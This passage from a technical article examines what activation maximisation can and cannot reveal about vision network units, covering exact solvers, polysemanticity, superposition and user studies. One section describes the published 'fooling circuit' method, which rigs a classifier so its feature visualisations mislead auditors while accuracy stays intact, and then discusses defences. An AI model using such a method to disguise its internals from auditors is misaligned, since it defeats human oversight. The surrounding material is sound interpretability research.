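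They also show that testing components one at a time can make them look more necessary than they are. In their toy example, the network outputs x₂ by combining its components with exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One component computes x₂ and two others compute x₁. A circuit of these three gives the right output because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a single component that still gives the right output.

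These guarantees cover small neighbourhoods of particular images, not the full pixel range. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art networks.

### From the maximiser to a feature

Researchers usually want to conclude more than these tests can prove. If a unit's maximiser shows stripes, the natural conclusion is that the unit detects stripes. This conclusion depends on three assumptions:

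- The unit responds to the maximiser for the same reasons that it responds to real images.
- Its strongest response is representative of its weaker ones.
- A single unit is the right part of the network to examine.

A proof of optimality supports none of them. It only shows that the search didn't miss an allowed input with a higher activation, and makes every assumption about the images explicit as a constraint.

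### Inputs unlike the training data

Zhu and Cangelosi warn that maximising over raw pixels tends to lead far from natural images. The two-input network shows how this can mislead even when the search is exact. Suppose that x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 1.5 in real data. The first hidden unit is then always off on that data, and the target responds only when x₁ is larger than x₂. But the maximiser over the whole square is (1, 1), where the activation comes entirely from the first hidden unit. Restricting x₁ + x₂ to at most 1.5 moves the maximiser to (1, 0), which reflects the target's behaviour on real data.

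Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) deliberately built this fault into large photo classifiers in *Don't trust your eyes*. In one layer of ResNet-50, they added units that stay inactive for natural images and become active only at the much higher activations that activation maximisation reaches. All 512 units of the layer then produced nearly identical pictures, while the network's accuracy did not change.

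Their other method, the fooling circuit, uses a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to donuts, and let k be a large constant. The manipulated unit A then computes

$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

For a photograph, B is zero and A behaves like the feather unit. For a synthetic image, C is zero and A behaves like the donut unit. A gradient search starts from noise, so it produces a donut even though A acts as a feather detector on every photograph. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, another photo classifier, and shuffled all the pictures. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They conclude that a regulator shouldn't rely on such pictures to audit a network that someone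 else trained.

Exact optimisation would help only partly against this kind of manipulation, even on a network small enough to solve. The solver considers both branches of the fooling circuit, so its starting point doesn't matter. But it returns an input from whichever branch reaches the higher value, and that may well be the donut. Excluding the first solution's activation pattern and solving again might reveal the feather. A better defence against added silent units is to maximise each suspicious unit over a set of inputs close to real images. If the maximum is zero or less, the unit has no effect on that set, and one can delete it before looking for maximisers.

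Ordinary networks show a milder form of the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues visualised the class units of an unmodified Inception-V1 and compared each layer's activations for these pictures with its activations for photographs. On their scale, 1 means that the activations for a "cat" picture are as similar to those for a cat photograph as another cat photograph's are, and 0 means that they are no more similar than those for a photograph from an unrelated class. The values were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The pictures therefore activated the right class unit through largely different activations in the earlier layers than photographs produce.

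Those pictures came from a gradient method with priors that make images look more natural. Unrestricted exact maximisers would probably do no better. A small ReLU network allows a more direct version of the test, because the solver also returns the pattern of active and inactive units at the maximiser. One can then count the training images that share that pattern or come close to it. If none share it, the effective weights at the maximiser don't apply to any training image.

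The usual remedies are to restrict the input set or to show the synthetic image alongside real images that strongly activate the unit. Adversarial training, which adds small, deliberately harmful changes to the training images, may also help. It changes the weights of dead pixels, as the corrupted training images of 2009 did, and discourages strong reactions to small changes that real images never contain. This should make maximisers look more like real data, but retraining may also change what the units respond to.

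### How little a maximiser determines

Even if the maximiser is a realistic image, it leaves most of the unit's behaviour undetermined. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for functions whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. They imagine a user who knows the exact maximiser, the exact minimiser and the values of f at both, and who has to predict f for other inputs. Always guessing the midpoint is a safe strategy, because

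$$\left| f(x) - \frac{f_{\max} + f_{\min}}{2} \right| \;\le\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

No other rule for estimating f(x) from the extreme values and their locations guarantees a smaller worst-case error if the user knows nothing else about f except that it is piecewise affine. For any rule and any such f, there is another piecewise affine function with the same maximiser, minimiser and extreme values on which the rule's worst error is at least half the range. It doesn't help to know that f is a trained neural network, or to ask only whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

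The theorem already assumes that the user has the exact maximiser, so solving a mixed integer program does not avoid it. Even a plain weighted sum of two inputs shows the problem:

$$f_1(x) = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad f_2(x) = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2$$

Both functions have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0). But at (1, 0), f₁ is 0.9 and f₂ is 0.1. The two functions differ across most of the square, by 0.27 on average. As with the digit images, the maximiser shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

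Of the types of function that Geirhos and colleagues list, a user can reliably predict only constant functions and affine functions of a single input. Knowing a limit on how quickly a function can change helps with the easier question of whether its value is closer to the maximum or the minimum, but only if the limit is small.

The theorem rules out predicting the unit's behaviour in general from the picture of the maximiser alone. This is less discouraging for someone who can solve the program, because they also have the network's weights. They can compute the effective weights, run the constrained tests above, and evaluate the unit on any image.

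### Units that respond to several patterns

A unit is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated patterns. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that a maximiser can miss features that produce, say, 70% of the maximum activation.

In the two-input network, the maximiser (1, 1) does not reveal that the unit also responds to (1, 0). That response reaches only a third of the maximum but may be more common. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, the unit fires for about 21% of them, and 60% of those belong to the peak at (1, 0). Someone who studied only the maximiser would then misunderstand most of the cases in which the unit fires.

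Using real images doesn't always solve this problem. Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers commonly look at the nine images that activate a unit most, but that all nine may show only one of the patterns the unit responds to. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite earlier advice to show images from several levels of activation, so that extreme cases don't dominate.

An exact search can do something similar with synthetic inputs by finding the input with the least ink that brings g to a moderate level, instead of maximising g. In the two-input network, requiring g ≥ 0.5 gives (1, 0), which uses one unit of ink, whereas (1, 1) uses two. The search can also list several maximisers.

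Once the list seems complete, one can test it by forbidding all the patterns at once. Forbidding only x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 leaves a maximum of 0.5, and forbidding only x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 leaves 1.5. Forbidding both lowers the maximum to 0, which proves that the unit fires only when at least one of the two patterns is present. For a digit classifier, such a proof would be far more informative than a collection of maximisers, but it may be impossible to find patterns that a person can name and that cover every case.

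### Whether the pictures help people

Between 2020 and 2023, several studies measured whether such pictures help people predict what a network will do. Borowski and colleagues studied feature maps in Inception-V1, where a feature map is the outputs of one convolutional filter at all positions. They showed participants images that strongly activate a feature map and images that barely activate it, then asked them which of two new photographs also activates it strongly.

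With synthetic images, the ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With real photographs, they were right 92% of the time and gave their correct answers almost four seconds faster. In another experiment, 23 people saw a single strongly activating image, and accuracy was 65% if it was synthetic and 73% if it was real. Experts did no better than lay participants. Results were only slightly better for feature maps chosen for their clear pictures than for random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

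The task was a fairly easy one, since the two photographs came from opposite ends of the activation range. One argument for synthetic images is that they isolate what causes a response, which a photograph of a bird on a branch can't do. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that argument directly. They covered part of a photograph with a square patch in two different positions and asked which version activates the unit more. They recruited 323 people online and used the answers of 50 for each type of reference image:

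| Reference images shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 68% |
| Real photographs, blurred photographs, or real and synthetic together | 66% to 67% |

The synthetic images helped, but no more than the alternatives did. Showing real and synthetic images together, a standard answer to the objections above, brought no measurable gain in this task. However, participants did better than chance even without reference images, presumably because they could guess which part of the photograph mattered.

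*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine vision models and found that neither larger models nor more training data made units easier for people to interpret. The newest models appeared to be harder to interpret than older ones.

Some recent work still judges maximisers by eye. Zhu and Cangelosi report that the pictures for class units such as "ladybug" show recognisable features of the class in three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, although the transformer's pictures are more diffuse. This is encouraging for class units, but the researchers knew in advance what each picture should show, and hidden units have no known class to check a picture against.

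Borowski and Zimmermann tested pictures made by gradient search with priors, so their percentages don't apply directly to exact maximisers. On a digit classifier, one could run a similar test without participants by multiplying each test digit by the maximiser pixel by pixel and adding up the products to get an overlap score. One could then rank the digits by this score and compare that ranking with their ranking by the unit's pre-activation. If the two rankings barely agree, or if ranking the digits by total ink matches the pre-activation ranking at least as well, the maximiser is a poor guide to how the unit treats digits.

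### Units, directions and learned features

A unit may also be the wrong thing to examine. A network can represent a concept as a direction, a weighted combination of many units. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use such directions to represent more concepts than they have units. A layer of n units allows at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Several studies found units whose activations match recognisable concepts, while another found that single units were no easier to interpret than random directions.

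Fischetti and Jo's digit classifier has only eight units per layer, too few for each of the ten digits to have its own. Some units must therefore help identify more than one digit, which could be one reason the units' maximisers look meaningless.

Exact activation maximisation works for directions too. If u contains a weight for each unit in layer k, one maximises

$$\sum_i u_i\, h_i^{(k)}$$

To maximize a direction in layer k instead of a single neuron, the program must also include the ReLUs of layer k itself. In the 8-8-8 network, a direction in the third layer needs up to 24 binary variables instead of 16. A feature of a sparse autoencoder whose encoder consists of weighted sums and ReLUs takes about as much computation to maximize, because it behaves like a unit in an additional layer.

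But the maximiser of a direction still depends on the other two assumptions, and a direction can have a misleading name. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that find the direction of a concept such as "horse" in a network's activations. They collected images without horses that a probe had wrongly classified as horses, and trained a second probe to recognise those. Over 148 concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy, and the second probes, trained without any images of the concept, averaged 74%. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy may therefore come from things that accompany the concept, such as a typical background.

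*SALVE* combines activation maximisation with two other checks, locating a feature in real photographs and editing the network's weights to see what the feature does. For one feature in a ResNet-18 photo classifier, maximisation produced an image with the texture of a golf ball. Suppressing a "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other classes. A "tower" feature responded to both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps, but suppressing it mainly reduced accuracy on petrol pumps. Activation maximisation could not have revealed this difference, because it depends on what the later layers do with the feature.

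On a small ReLU network, a mixed integer program can answer the same question exactly. It compares the network with a copy in which the unit's output is fixed at zero, gives both the same input, and maximises the difference between their outputs in each direction. If neither maximum exceeds a chosen tolerance, setting the unit to zero changes the output by at most that tolerance for every allowed image, however strongly the maximising image activates the unit.
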